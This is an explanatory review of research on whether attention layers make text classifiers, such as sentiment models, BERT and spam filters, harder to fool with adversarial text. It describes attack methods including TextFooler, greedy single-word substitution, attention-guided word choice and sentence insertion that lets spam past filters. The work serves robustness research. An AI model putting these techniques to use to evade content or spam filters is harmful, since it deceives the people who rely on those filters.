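# Attention layers and the adversarial robustness of text classifiers

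## What are attention layers, adversarial texts and spurious features?

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review, or "toxic" or "harmless" to an online comment. Many classifiers are neural networks, and many of these contain attention, a component that gives some words more weight than others when the network computes the label. These classifiers often mislabel texts that someone has deliberately altered slightly. A misspelling or a swapped synonym that wouldn't bother a reader can change the label from "positive" to "negative". A classifier is robust to the extent that it keeps the right label under such changes. Whether attention makes a classifier more robust must be tested by experiment, and the result depends a good deal on how the experimenter defines attention, attack and robustness.

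### From words to a label

A network computes with numbers, so it first looks up each word in a table of vectors, each usually a few hundred numbers long. Developers either learn this table during training or start from a ready-made one such as GloVe, in which words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. The text becomes a sequence of vectors, one per word, which can be any length. Types of classifier differ in how they turn this sequence into a single label.

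The simplest way is to average the word vectors. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced fastText, which adds up the word vectors x_1 to x_N, divides by N and passes the result to a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum per label. The softmax function then converts these sums into probabilities. Averaging ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average. fastText recovers some of the order by adding vectors for short word sequences. *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (2020), a review of the field, also describes the Deep Average Network, which puts further layers between the average and the label. Although averaging is crude, it does well when vocabulary alone is enough to identify the label. In Joulin and colleagues' comparison, fastText with word pairs reached 95.7%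 accuracy at sorting Yelp reviews into positive and negative, the same as a very deep convolutional network.

A convolutional network (CNN) works on short windows of text. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014), a filter, which is a small set of learned weights, moves along the sentence and produces one number for each window of, say, three words. The network uses many filters of several widths and keeps only the largest number from each. A softmax layer then turns these maxima into label probabilities. A filter can therefore respond to "not good" as a unit, wherever it appears in the text.

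An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network that processes the words of a text one after another. At each position t, it computes a hidden state h_t from the previous hidden state and the current word. The hidden state for "good" can therefore differ between "not good" and "very good". A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, adds a second pass from the end of the text to the beginning, so that each word's state also reflects the words after it. The network then has to reduce these states, one per word, to a single vector, commonly by taking their plain average.

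### The attention layer

An attention layer replaces that plain average with a weighted one and lets training determine the weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out the standard form. Each hidden state h_i first receives a score s_i. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the weights combine the states into one vector c:

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

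c = Σ_i a_i h_i

The weights are positive and sum to one. Raising a word's score by 1 multiplies its weight, relative to every other word's, by about 2.72. If all scores are equal, each of the n words gets a weight of 1/n and the layer computes the plain average, so a network with an attention layer can do everything the averaging network can.

The scores come from comparing each hidden state h_i with a query vector q. Jain and Wallace use two formulas: the additive score v·tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 q), where v, W_1 and W_2 are learned, and the scaled dot product h_i·q/√m, where m is the length of the vectors. In question answering, the query represents the question. A review classifier has no question, so the query can be a learned vector that is the same for every text, as in the BiLSTM baseline of *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact* (2020).

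The six-word review "I truly enjoyed my visit here" is short enough to work through by hand. The scores and hidden states below are invented. Each hidden state has one number instead of hundreds, and we assume this number is high for praise.

| Word | Score s_i | exp(s_i) | Weight a_i | State h_i | a_i h_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| truly | 1 | 2.72 | 0.172 | 0.5 | 0.086 |
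| enjoyed | 2 | 7.39 | 0.467 | 2.0 | 0.934 |
| my | 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| visit | 1 | 2.72 | 0.172 | 0.2 | 0.034 |
| here | 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| Sum | | 15.83 | 1.000 | 2.7 | 1.054 |

The attention layer passes on c = 1.05, where the plain average would be 2.7/6 = 0.45. Let the last layer compute the probability of "positive" as 1/(1 + exp(−(2c − 1))). With attention that comes to 0.75, with the plain average to 0.475, which is just on the negative side. (This is no argument for attention, since a network trained with averaging would have settled on a different last layer.)

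The sentence comes from Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019). *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* reports its attention weights from an LSTM with an attention layer, trained on Yelp reviews. "Enjoyed" received the highest weight, 0.528, followed by "my" at 0.130. The weight on "my" is less odd than it looks, because the layer weights hidden states rather than words, and the state at "my" already contains information from "enjoyed". For the same reason, researchers dispute how faithful attention weights are, meaning how well they reflect what the prediction depends on.

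### Self-attention and pre-training

Self-attention uses the same arithmetic for another purpose. Instead of boiling the text down to one vector, it computes a new vector for every word out of all the words in the text. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built a whole network on it, the Transformer, which they designed for machine translation. Each word's vector, multiplied by three learned matrices, yields a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The score between word i and word j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the key length d_k:

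s_ij = q_i·k_j / √d_k

For each i, softmax over all j gives weights a_ij, and the new vector for word i is Σ_j a_ij v_j. Six words give 36 weights, compared with six in the attention layer. The scores are divided by √d_k because dot products of vectors with many components tend to be large, and large scores push softmax into a region where training signals almost vanish. If the components are independent with variance 1, the dot product has variance d_k.

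The original Transformer runs eight such computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, and its encoder, the half that represents the input, has six layers. Self-attention, like averaging, ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues add to each word vector a vector that encodes the word's position. Within a layer, self-attention connects any two words directly, whereas in an LSTM information passes through every state between them.

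BERT, the self-attention encoder that most robustness studies test, turns the text into a single vector, and a further layer computes the label from that vector. Its developers pre-trained it on a large body of unlabelled text, mainly to fill in words that they had hidden. Users then fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own labelled texts. Pre-training exposes the network to words and constructions that a labelled dataset may contain rarely or never, and it contributes a lot to BERT's accuracy. On unaltered Yelp reviews, Hsieh and colleagues measured sentiment accuracy of 93.7% for fine-tuned BERT, 90.7% for their LSTM, which is a recurrent network, and 87.3% for a smaller BERT that they trained without pre-training.

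### Three comparisons under one name

"With and without attention" can describe three experiments that have little to do with each other.

One approach is to add an attention layer to a recurrent network and leave the rest unchanged. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) includes both a BiLSTM that averages its hidden states and a version with attention, BiLSTM+A, that takes their weighted mean. The two may still differ in other ways, because Xu and colleagues tuned settings such as the number of layers and units for their classifiers. They also call the added component a "self-attention layer", which can be confusing because it pools the states into one vector and is not the self-attention of a Transformer.

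Another approach is to replace the encoder, comparing a self-attention network with a recurrent or convolutional one. Hsieh and colleagues' LSTM and their BERT without pre-training are one such pair. Because the LSTM also has an attention layer on top, the difference between the two models is evidence about self-attention versus recurrence and cannot show the effect of attention in general.

The remaining experiment compares a pre-trained Transformer with one trained from scratch. Hsieh and colleagues included a BERT without pre-training to isolate the effect of pre-training, but they gave it only three self-attention layers because their training data were limited, so the models also differ in size. The term "from scratch" is also imprecise, because an LSTM that starts from GloVe vectors has had some pre-training.

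The common comparison of BERT with an LSTM changes the encoder, the pre-training and usually the size all at once. For example, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ran one attack against BERT, a convolutional network and a recurrent network. This is a fair way to test an attack, but it does little to isolate what attention contributes.

### Adversarial texts and those who write them

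An adversarial example is a text that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, even though the correct label has not changed. That last condition needs more care with text than with images, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a review, while faint noise does not change what a photograph shows. As Xu and colleagues point out, without this condition an attacker could replace "amazing" with "awful" and claim success, even though the classifier would be right to change its answer. They asked human judges to check the output of six attack methods and found that the original label often no longer applied.

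Character-level attacks imitate typing errors, such as "acheive" or a letter from a neighbouring key, or replace a lowercase l with a capital I. A classifier that works with whole words has to treat the misspelt word as unknown because the word is not in its vocabulary. A spellchecker undoes many of these changes, according to *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, in the documentation of the attack library TextAttack.

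Word-level attacks swap one word for another of similar meaning. The replacements come from a thesaurus, a language model, or the words whose vectors are closest to the original word's. In their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) warn that these neighbours include opposites, such as "fast" and "slow", because opposites occur in the same contexts. Attackers therefore prefer vectors adjusted so that only synonyms lie close together, and they add filters, such as requiring the new word to be the same part of speech.

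A third kind of attack inserts a phrase without changing the existing words. A short sequence that causes errors when inserted into many different texts is called a universal trigger, and the attacker has to find it only once.

How much damage an attack does also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's full design and parameters and can compute gradients, which estimate how much each possible change would move the output. The attacker can also read the attention weights and target the word with the largest one. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and observe the answers. TextFooler, a black-box attack by Jin and colleagues, deletes each word in turn, measures how far the predicted score moves, and then replaces words, starting with the most influential, until the label changes. Xu and colleagues note that a real service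 might reveal only the label, which would make this harder. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. They train a second network to write adversarial texts, and this network needs access to the classifier only during its training.

All of these are direct attacks if the attacker builds them against the model being tested. A transferred attack reuses texts that fooled another model. Xu and colleagues tested BERT only with transferred attacks, using texts built against their BiLSTMs and CNN. A model may classify transferred texts correctly because it is robust, or just because its weaknesses differ from those of the model the texts were built against, and only a direct attack can show which is true.

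### Measuring robustness

Studies of adversarial robustness commonly report three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test texts that the model classifies correctly. After-attack accuracy is the share of test texts that it still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the attack causes the intended error. Its denominator is usually smaller than that of the other two, because attackers normally skip texts that the model already misclassifies.

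TextAttack's documentation reports an attack on an LSTM using 200 film reviews. The model classified 157 of them correctly, a clean accuracy of 78.5%. The attack succeeded on 128 of these, a success rate of 81.5%. The model still classified 29 of the 200 reviews correctly, an after-attack accuracy of 14.5%. When the attacker tries every correctly classified text and no others, after-attack accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − success rate).

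Two models can therefore tie on one measure and differ on another. Suppose that, out of 100 test texts, model A classifies 90 correctly and the attack breaks 45 of them, while model B classifies 75 correctly and the attack breaks 30. Both end with 45 correct texts, an after-attack accuracy of 45%, but the attack's success rate is 45/90, or 50%, against A and 30/75, or 40%, against B. The two models are equally accurate under attack. B's lower success rate is some evidence that its design resists changes better, though the texts that only A classified correctly may have been borderline cases that were easy to break.

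Hsieh and colleagues avoid that last difficulty by attacking 100 texts that all their models classify correctly. Every model is then tested on the same texts, but the sample leans towards easy ones, and with 100 texts a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Success rates also mean little without the attacker's budget. In the TextAttack run, successful attacks altered 15.5% of the words on average. Xu and colleagues instead adjust each attack until accuracy falls to a set level, roughly 90%, 80% or 70% on Yelp, and then compare how much each attack has damaged the text.

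### Spurious features and genuine cues

A classifier can be accurate because it relies on spurious features, which are words or patterns that predict the label in one dataset but do not bear on the correct label. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) give the example of "Spielberg", which appears mostly in positive film reviews because critics have liked many of Steven Spielberg's films. The name does not make a review positive, whereas "wonderful" predicts the positive label and is also a reason to assign it. Word counts alone cannot distinguish the two, since a statistic such as pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often a word occurs with a label than it would by chance, may be high for both.

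To decide whether a word is spurious, Wang and Culotta imagine another word in its place. Replacing "Spielberg" with "Kevin" after "under the direction of" should not change the label, so "Spielberg" is spurious. Replacing "refreshing" with "rare" in "it's refreshing to see a movie that" probably should change it. The distinction rests on human judgement, and their two annotators agreed on 96% of the words. Spurious words often do no harm on an ordinary test set, because its texts come from the same source as the training texts and contain the same coincidences. They can cause errors when a coincidence no longer holds, as in a negative review of a Spielberg film.

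Some researchers use the term "spurious" more broadly. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish a feature's necessity, which is how likely the label is to change if another word replaces the feature, from its sufficiency, which is how likely the feature is to produce the label when added to a text with a different label. A director's name scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, and they count it as spurious too, although readers need it to understand the text. In the narrower sense, only features like the director's name are spurious. A classifier that labels a text negative whenever it contains "not" has a different fault, which is that it ignores the rest of the sentence.

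An attack can succeed without exploiting a spurious feature. Hsieh and colleagues flipped BERT's answer on the six-word review above from positive to negative by changing "enjoyed", a genuine cue, to "jammed". It is debatable whether the changed review is still positive. But if the replacement had been "relished", and the classifier had failed because that word was rare in its training data, the classifier would have depended on the right word and still have been easy to fool. If changing "Spielberg" to "Kevin" flips another review, that failure does come from a spurious feature. The attack success rate counts both kinds of flip equally, so a falling rate may mean that a model has stopped depending on directors' names, or only that it has learned more synonyms.

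## Does adding an attention layer to an LSTM make it harder to fool?

The most direct test is to train the same LSTM with and without an attention layer and attack both. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) come closest to this in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*. They trained six spam filters, including a plain LSTM and an LSTM with one attention layer, and ran the same set of attacks on all six. Under the most damaging attack on their main dataset, the LSTM with attention still classified 76.32% of the emails correctly, compared with 55.38% for the plain LSTM. This gap depends heavily on how they chose the words to attack, and the attention layer also gives the network access to information that the plain LSTM discards.

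### Two filters and three ways to choose words

Both filters take up to 350 words of an email as input, after a clean-up that removes punctuation, numbers and very common words and reduces the rest to their stems. Each word becomes a vector of 50 numbers, and the LSTM computes a hidden state of 32 numbers at each position. The plain filter passes only the final state to the last layer, which computes the probability of spam. The other filter uses an attention layer to combine all 350 states into one vector of 32 numbers, and passes that to the last layer instead. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, 2024), the master's thesis behind the paper, lists the same optimiser and learning rate for both. The remaining four filters are a convolutional network, a "dense" network of fully connected layers, a small Transformer, and DistilBERT, a compressed version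 of BERT and the only pre-trained model of the six.

The emails come from three public collections. Enron Spam has about 34,000 emails, half of them spam. SpamAssassin has about 9,400, a quarter spam, and TREC 2007 has about 75,000, two thirds spam. A fifth of each collection served as the test set.

An attack starts by scoring words, and Hotoğlu and colleagues compare three scores. "Spam weights" feeds a single word to the plain LSTM and records the probability of spam. "Replace one" replaces one word with an unknown token, the placeholder for words outside the vocabulary, and measures how much the plain LSTM's output for the whole email changes. "Attention weights" uses the weights from the attention layer of the filter that has one. The attack then picks words that indicate spam in spam emails and words that indicate legitimate mail in legitimate emails.

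The attack then changes the chosen words, which make up 3% of the corpus, or 0.3% for the much larger TREC 2007. It replaces them with the unknown token, deletes them, swaps in synonyms or antonyms, or alters about 30% of their letters. Unlike TextFooler, it makes its changes only once, so an attacker who kept trying would probably do more damage.

### The results on three datasets

Each cell below shows accuracy after the attack, as a percentage of all test emails, first for the plain LSTM and then for the LSTM with attention. Clean accuracy is in brackets after the dataset's name.

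| Dataset | Words chosen by | Unknown token | Deletion | Synonym | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron Spam (98.56 / 99.08) | Spam weights | 55.38 / 76.32 | 65.35 / 80.49 | 96.34 / 97.42 | 85.11 / 89.80 |
| | Attention weights | 86.67 / 91.99 | 96.14 / 95.60 | 97.33 / 97.14 | 97.12 / 96.74 |
| | Replace one | 82.47 / 90.48 | 96.71 / 95.85 | 95.09 / 94.57 | 96.96 / 96.06 |
| SpamAssassin (99.46 / 99.41) | Spam weights | 31.96 / 49.55 | 31.96 / 49.55 | 96.95 / 99.31 | 54.04 / 66.86 |
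| | Attention weights | 84.66 / 95.19 | 84.87 / 95.14 | 97.65 / 98.66 | 86.85 / 68.20 |
| | Replace one | 91.02 / 92.04 | 91.02 / 92.09 | 97.65 / 98.66 | 84.39 / 62.64 |
| TREC 2007 (99.40 / 99.67) | Spam weights | 78.12 / 90.13 | 78.87 / 89.47 | 99.11 / 99.38 | 90.51 / 95.09 |
| | Attention weights | 98.93 / 99.38 | 99.04 / 99.42 | 99.14 / 99.39 | 99.02 / 99.50 |
| | Replace one | 97.29 / 98.76 | 98.46 / 98.99 | 99.16 / 99.39 | 98.81 / 99.24 |

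With spam weights, the filter with attention does better than the plain LSTM on every dataset and every kind of change, including the antonyms and the three other letter changes that are not in the table. On Enron, the plain LSTM drops 43 percentage points with unknown tokens, and the filter with attention drops 23.

The other two scores give a weaker result. On Enron, attention has a clear lead only for unknown tokens, by 5 points with attention weights and 8 with replace one. It is slightly ahead for antonyms and deleted letters, and slightly behind for the other five changes. Hotoğlu and colleagues write that the attention filter loses the least accuracy under these two scores. This is true compared with the dense network, the Transformer or DistilBERT, but the plain LSTM often loses less. For example, when they deleted words chosen by attention weights, the plain LSTM lost 2.4 points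 and the filter with attention lost 3.5.

On SpamAssassin the order reverses for some letter changes. When words are chosen by replace one, swapping letters leaves the plain LSTM at 84.39% and the filter with attention at 62.64%. Deleting or replacing letters has much the same effect, while inserting letters leaves the two about level. The attention filter's large drop is odd, because a misspelt word normally falls outside the vocabulary, and replacing the words with the unknown token lowered that filter's score by only about 7 points. Hotoğlu describes the SpamAssassin results as similar to those on Enron, which doesn't fit these figures.

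The filter with attention leads in 57 of 72 comparisons across all datasets, scores and changes to words or letters. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because all 72 comparisons come from three pairs of trained networks. Hotoğlu reports no repeated training runs, so a gap of half a point could easily be due to chance. The results may also contain copying errors, since the plain LSTM's synonym result on Enron under "replace one" exactly matches the dense network's.

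Synonym replacement has small effects, but they matter because it is the change most likely to leave the correct label intact. Deleting the most telling words of an email may leave a text that no reader could classify either, and Hotoğlu and colleagues admit that they could not easily verify whether an altered email was still spam. When spam weights determine which words are replaced with synonyms, attention preserves about half a point of accuracy on Enron after allowing for its higher clean accuracy, about 2.4 points on SpamAssassin and none on TREC 2007. The attack was also mild, because many of the chosen words had no synonym and stayed unchanged.

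### Which emails the filters got wrong

Accuracy does not show whether a filter let spam through or blocked legitimate mail. The tables give counts of each error, but two of their labels appear to be swapped. On SpamAssassin, "true positives" and "false positives" always add up to 1,394, and the test set has 1,391 legitimate emails and 480 spam emails. These two columns must therefore count legitimate mail, and the sums for the other datasets are consistent with this.

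On that reading, when unknown tokens replaced the words chosen by spam weights on Enron, the plain LSTM recognised only 241 of 3,247 legitimate emails but caught 3,494 of 3,497 spam emails. It labelled almost everything as spam. Labelling every email as spam would give 51.9% accuracy on this test set, so the LSTM's 55.38% is close to the worst result this kind of failure can produce. The filter with attention recognised 1,655 legitimate emails and caught 3,492 spam emails, so its 21-point lead comes entirely from legitimate mail.

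The plain LSTM missed 58 spam emails before the attack and only 3 after it. This contradicts the explanation by Hotoğlu and colleagues, who say the attack removes spam words from spam, which then passes as legitimate. A spammer would have gained nothing from this attack against either filter, but someone who wanted a company's real mail to end up in the spam folder would have done well against both, and better against the plain LSTM.

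Inserting whole sentences into emails did get spam through. Hotoğlu and colleagues chose the sentences by the total spam weight of their words. On TREC 2007, the attack they call "add spam sentence" left the plain LSTM at 96.00% and the filter with attention at 74.55%. The filter with attention missed 3,826 of 10,011 spam emails, compared with 569 for the plain LSTM. They describe this attack as adding spam sentences to legitimate mail, which should not make spam harder to catch, so the names of the two insertion attacks may be swapped. On SpamAssassin, the same attack hardly affected either filter.

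On Enron, attention seems to help against inserted sentences. The LSTM with attention scores 95.86% under the "add spam sentence" attack, compared with 86.40% for the plain LSTM. The higher figure is hard to trust because the row for added spam sentences is identical to the row for added legitimate sentences. When both attacks run together, the attention filter's spam counts also match the convolutional network's counts for added spam sentences alone. The TREC result has no such obvious fault and is the study's clearest case of attention making a filter easier for a spammer to fool.

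The filters trained on Enron also classified 1,000 emails written by GPT-3.5, half of them spam. These emails are new texts rather than altered ones, so they test how well the filters handle unfamiliar writing. The plain LSTM classified 45.6% correctly and the LSTM with attention 39.8%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. Both models caught only 28 of the 500 spam emails each. DistilBERT, which is pre-trained, classified 71% of the emails correctly.

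### Whose weaknesses the attack targets

Spam weights and replace one both come from the plain LSTM, so they attack that filter directly and the one with attention by transfer. Transferred attacks tend to do less damage, so some of the attention filter's lead might have appeared with any second network. Hotoğlu and colleagues attribute the plain LSTM's heavy losses under spam weights to the use of an LSTM to supply the scores. The other filters trained from scratch fit this explanation. With unknown tokens on Enron, the dense network kept 81.08%, the Transformer 85.60% and the convolutional network 88.82%, all better than either LSTM. DistilBERT is the exception, falling to 55.38%, the same as the plain LSTM.

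The attention-weights score instead puts the filter with attention at a disadvantage, because it uses inside information about that filter. The filter still keeps its lead for unknown tokens, by 5 points on Enron and 10.5 on SpamAssassin. These are probably the best results for attention in the study.

These results would be stronger evidence if attention weights were a good guide to the words that matter, but here they were a poor guide. On Enron, unknown tokens reduced the attention filter to 91.99% when the attack selected words using the filter's own attention weights, and to 76.32% when it used the plain LSTM's spam weights. On SpamAssassin, the figures were 95.19% and 49.55%. The attack based on the filter's attention weights thus did far less damage than the one that used no information from inside the filter. A strong direct attack on this filter might do even more damage. A fairer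 test would compute spam weights separately from each filter and use them to attack that filter.

Transfer doesn't explain every result either. The letter swaps on SpamAssassin under replace one and the inserted sentences on TREC 2007 both relied on scores from the plain LSTM, but they hurt the filter with attention more. Either that filter has weaknesses of its own in these cases, or those training runs turned out badly.

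### The missing pooling control

Even with a perfectly fair attack, the comparison could not isolate what the attention weights do. Let w and b be the parameters of the last layer, and σ the function that turns its sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The two filters, and a third one that Hotoğlu and colleagues did not train, compute the probability of spam as follows:

Final state only: p = σ(w·h_350 + b)

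Plain average: p = σ(w·(1/350) Σ_i h_i + b)

Attention: p = σ(w·Σ_i a_i h_i + b)

Going from the first line to the third changes two things. The last layer receives all 350 states instead of one, and training determines how much each state counts. In the first filter, an informative word near the start of a long email affects the answer only if the LSTM keeps information about it through every later step, and each step can overwrite part of that information. Averaging the states removes this bottleneck without attention, as does maximum pooling, which takes the largest value of each of the 32 components across the email.

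The missing experiment, which would take little work, is to train the same LSTM with average pooling and again with maximum pooling, then attack both versions. If the averaging version kept about 76% on Enron where the plain LSTM kept 55%, the gain would come from reading every state, and the learned weights would have added nothing. If it stayed near 55%, the gain would come from the weights. Hotoğlu and colleagues say the attention layer helps the network retain long sequences, but an average over all states might do that as well.

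The convolutional network offers a hint, since it has no attention and uses maximum pooling. With words chosen by spam weights, it compares with the attention filter as follows (after-attack accuracy in per cent):

| Dataset | Change | LSTM with attention | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron Spam | Unknown token | 76.32 | 88.82 |
| Enron Spam | Deletion | 80.49 | 77.58 |
| SpamAssassin | Unknown token | 49.55 | 48.37 |
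| SpamAssassin | Deletion | 49.55 | 48.37 |
| TREC 2007 | Unknown token | 90.13 | 92.73 |
| TREC 2007 | Deletion | 89.47 | 89.86 |

The two networks are within three points of each other, except for the unknown tokens on Enron, where the convolutional network is far ahead. A network can evidently reach this level of resistance without attention. But the convolutional network cannot replace the missing control, because it differs from the LSTM in much more than its pooling and the attack on it was also transferred from another model.

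Xu and colleagues' averaging and attention BiLSTMs are the right kind of pair to compare, but after-attack accuracy cannot show which is harder to fool because Xu and colleagues fixed it in advance.

### An ablation without an attack

Liang and Liu (2025), in *Robust Text Classification via Improved CNN, Unbalanced BiLSTM, and Multi-Head Attention*, report an ablation, in which they remove attention from their model to see what it contributes. They also test the model under attack, but they don't combine the two experiments. Their classifier passes the text through convolutional filters and then through a BiLSTM that mixes its forward and backward states in a learned proportion. An eight-head attention layer follows, with queries, keys and values that all come from the BiLSTM. In the terms used here, this is self-attention, unlike the single pooling layer in the spam filter.

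The classifier's clean accuracy was 91.2% without attention and 92.8% with eight-head attention. When Liang and Liu replaced the eight heads with a single one, accuracy fell to 86.5%, well below the version without attention. So even on unaltered text, the benefit depended on the kind of attention they added.

The attack tests used two methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the network's gradients to find changes that increase its error. The other method, TextFooler, was restricted to synonyms from the dictionary WordNet and to sentences that stay close in meaning to the original. The full model kept 92.85% accuracy under FGSM and 90.63% under TextFooler. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more extensive pre-training, kept 88.47% and 86.32%. A combination of an LSTM and a convolutional network kept 85.61% and 84.03%, and a plain convolutional network came last.

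Liang and Liu credit the attention and the modified BiLSTM for their model's lead. But the rival models differ from the full model in many other ways, and Liang and Liu did not attack the version without attention. The attack results can't be combined with the ablation results either, because the full model scores slightly higher under the gradient attack (92.85%) than on unaltered text in the ablation (92.8%), so the two figures almost certainly come from different tests. Running both attacks on the version without attention would have provided the comparison needed to test their explanation.

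## Are self-attention encoders more robust than recurrent ones?

The claim that self-attention encoders are more robust comes from Hsieh and colleagues, who attacked an LSTM and two versions of BERT by changing a single word in each text. On Yelp reviews, their strongest attack fooled the LSTM on 79% of texts and BERT on 52%. Their LSTM already has an attention layer, so these figures help compare self-attention with recurrence but don't show what attention itself adds.

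The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it is about the same for a small BERT without pre-training. The altered reviews are a bigger problem, because human raters often couldn't recover the original sentiment, especially in the reviews that fooled the LSTM. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use newer models but change too many things at once to show whether self-attention encoders are more robust.

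### How the attacks choose a word

The three models classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Hsieh and colleagues drew 100 reviews that all three classified correctly and tried to change each review's predicted label by replacing one word.

The random attack replaces a word with any other word from the vocabulary. The synonym attack starts at the first word of the review and tries each of its synonyms. If none works, it restores the original word and moves to the next one. The greedy attack first blanks out each word in turn to find the one whose removal changes the output most, then tries word after word from the vocabulary in that position until the label changes. A constrained version of the greedy attack favors replacements that barely change the network's vector for the sentence. The attention attacks replace the word with the highest or the lowest attention weight.

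The table gives the success rate of each attack in per cent.

| Attack | LSTM with attention layer | BERT | BERT without pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Synonym list | 27 | 6 | 15 |
| Least-attended word | 16 | 11 | 32 |
| Most-attended word | 62 | 17 | 35 |
| Greedy | 79 | 52 | 53 |
| Greedy, constrained | 78 | 50 | 53 |

A success rate p measured on n texts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 texts, that is 4.1 percentage points for the LSTM's 79% and 5.0 for BERT's 52%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors, or 6.4 points. The same calculation gives the following differences for the other attacks, in percentage points with one standard error.

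| Attack | LSTM minus BERT | LSTM minus BERT without pre-training | BERT without pre-training minus BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym list | 21 ± 5.0 | 12 ± 5.7 | 9 ± 4.3 |
| Least-attended word | 5 ± 4.8 | −16 ± 5.9 | 21 ± 5.6 |
| Most-attended word | 45 ± 6.1 | 27 ± 6.8 | 18 ± 6.1 |
| Greedy | 27 ± 6.4 | 26 ± 6.4 | 1 ± 7.1 |

The LSTM is clearly easier to fool than BERT under three of the four attacks, by more than four standard errors each. It is also easier to fool than the BERT without pre-training under the greedy attack and when the attacker replaces the most-attended word. The 12-point gap on synonyms is just over two standard errors, which is weak evidence in a table with twelve comparisons.

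When the attacker replaces the least-attended word, the order reverses and the LSTM is more robust. The attack flips 32% of reviews for the BERT without pre-training and 16% for the LSTM, a difference of 2.7 standard errors. This contradicts Hsieh and colleagues' claim that attacks, including attention attacks, consistently succeed less often against both self-attention models than against the LSTM. The result is easy to miss because they summarise the attention attacks by each model's highest rate, which is 62% for the LSTM and 35% for the BERT without pre-training.

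These standard errors are probably somewhat too large, because they are calculated as if the models' results were independent, when all three models were tested on the same 100 reviews. But they cover only the variation from sampling those reviews. Hsieh and colleagues report one network of each kind, and a second training run might have moved the rates by several points.

### Architecture and pre-training

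The LSTM and the small BERT are the better pair for comparing encoders, since neither had BERT's pre-training. The 26-point gap between them under the greedy attack is the study's best evidence that self-attention itself helps. Hsieh and colleagues also give a theorem about how little attention scores may change when one word is changed. The small BERT was less accurate than the LSTM on unaltered reviews (87.3% against 90.7%), so better learning of the task can't easily explain the gap. However, Hsieh and colleagues do not report the LSTM classifier's size or its initial word vectors, so the two networks may differ in more than the encoder.

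The attention attacks are less useful for comparing the two encoders, because the weights mean different things in each. In the LSTM, a word's weight is the share its state contributes to the vector from which the network computes the label. For BERT, Hsieh and colleagues averaged the first layer's weights over all heads, but eleven more layers follow before the label. They also tried the last layer's weights, and the attack then succeeded less than 10% of the time. An attacker who reads the weights therefore learns more about the LSTM than about BERT, which partly explains the 45-point gap.

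Comparing the two BERTs should show what pre-training adds. It makes no measurable difference against the greedy attack, where the rates are 52% and 53%. The rate falls from 15% to 6% when the attacker must use synonyms, and by 18 to 21 points when the attacker picks words by attention weight. Pre-training may help against synonyms because it exposes BERT to many of them in similar contexts. This would help little when the attacker can pick any word in the vocabulary, including "terrible".

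Size could also explain part of this difference, because the pre-trained BERT has twelve layers and the other has three. But a larger network isn't always harder to fool. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports attacks on classifiers fine-tuned from two families of Transformer language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Larger models were usually harder to attack, but on one task increasing size did not improve robustness.

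*SCAT* (Wu and Yeung, 2023) tests a defence on two networks of the same size, BERT and a randomly initialised Transformer, each with twelve layers, twelve heads and the same vector length. The defence trains a network without labels to give a text and its altered versions similar vectors. It improved BERT and also made randomly initialised networks robust. So a self-attention encoder can acquire some robustness without BERT's original pre-training, provided that its own training includes altered texts.

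More training on ordinary data has a less predictable effect. It appears that it can make a model easier or harder to fool, depending on the data and the attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) compares a BERT fine-tuned directly on one dataset with BERTs first fine-tuned on a related one. With direct fine-tuning, a word-replacement attack called A2T succeeded 25.4% of the time. Earlier training on one related dataset lowered the rate to 19.0%. Earlier training on another raised it to 33.0%, but also raised clean accuracy from 78.0% to 80.8%. Under TextFooler, all three rates were between 64% and 67%.

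### What the human raters saw

The greedy attack may reverse a review's real sentiment, for example by replacing "good" with "bad". Hsieh and colleagues therefore showed texts from the constrained greedy attack to raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with three raters per text. The raters' answers matched the original label 52.1% of the time for the LSTM's adversarial texts and 68.8% of the time for BERT's. The raters also found BERT's texts more natural.

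The raters did hardly better than chance on the texts that fooled the LSTM, since guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match the label half the time. Some of those texts are still fair tests. For instance, after the attack replaced "my" with "cello", the LSTM called "I truly enjoyed cello visit here" negative, though most readers would still call it positive. But the raters' answers suggest that there are few such texts.

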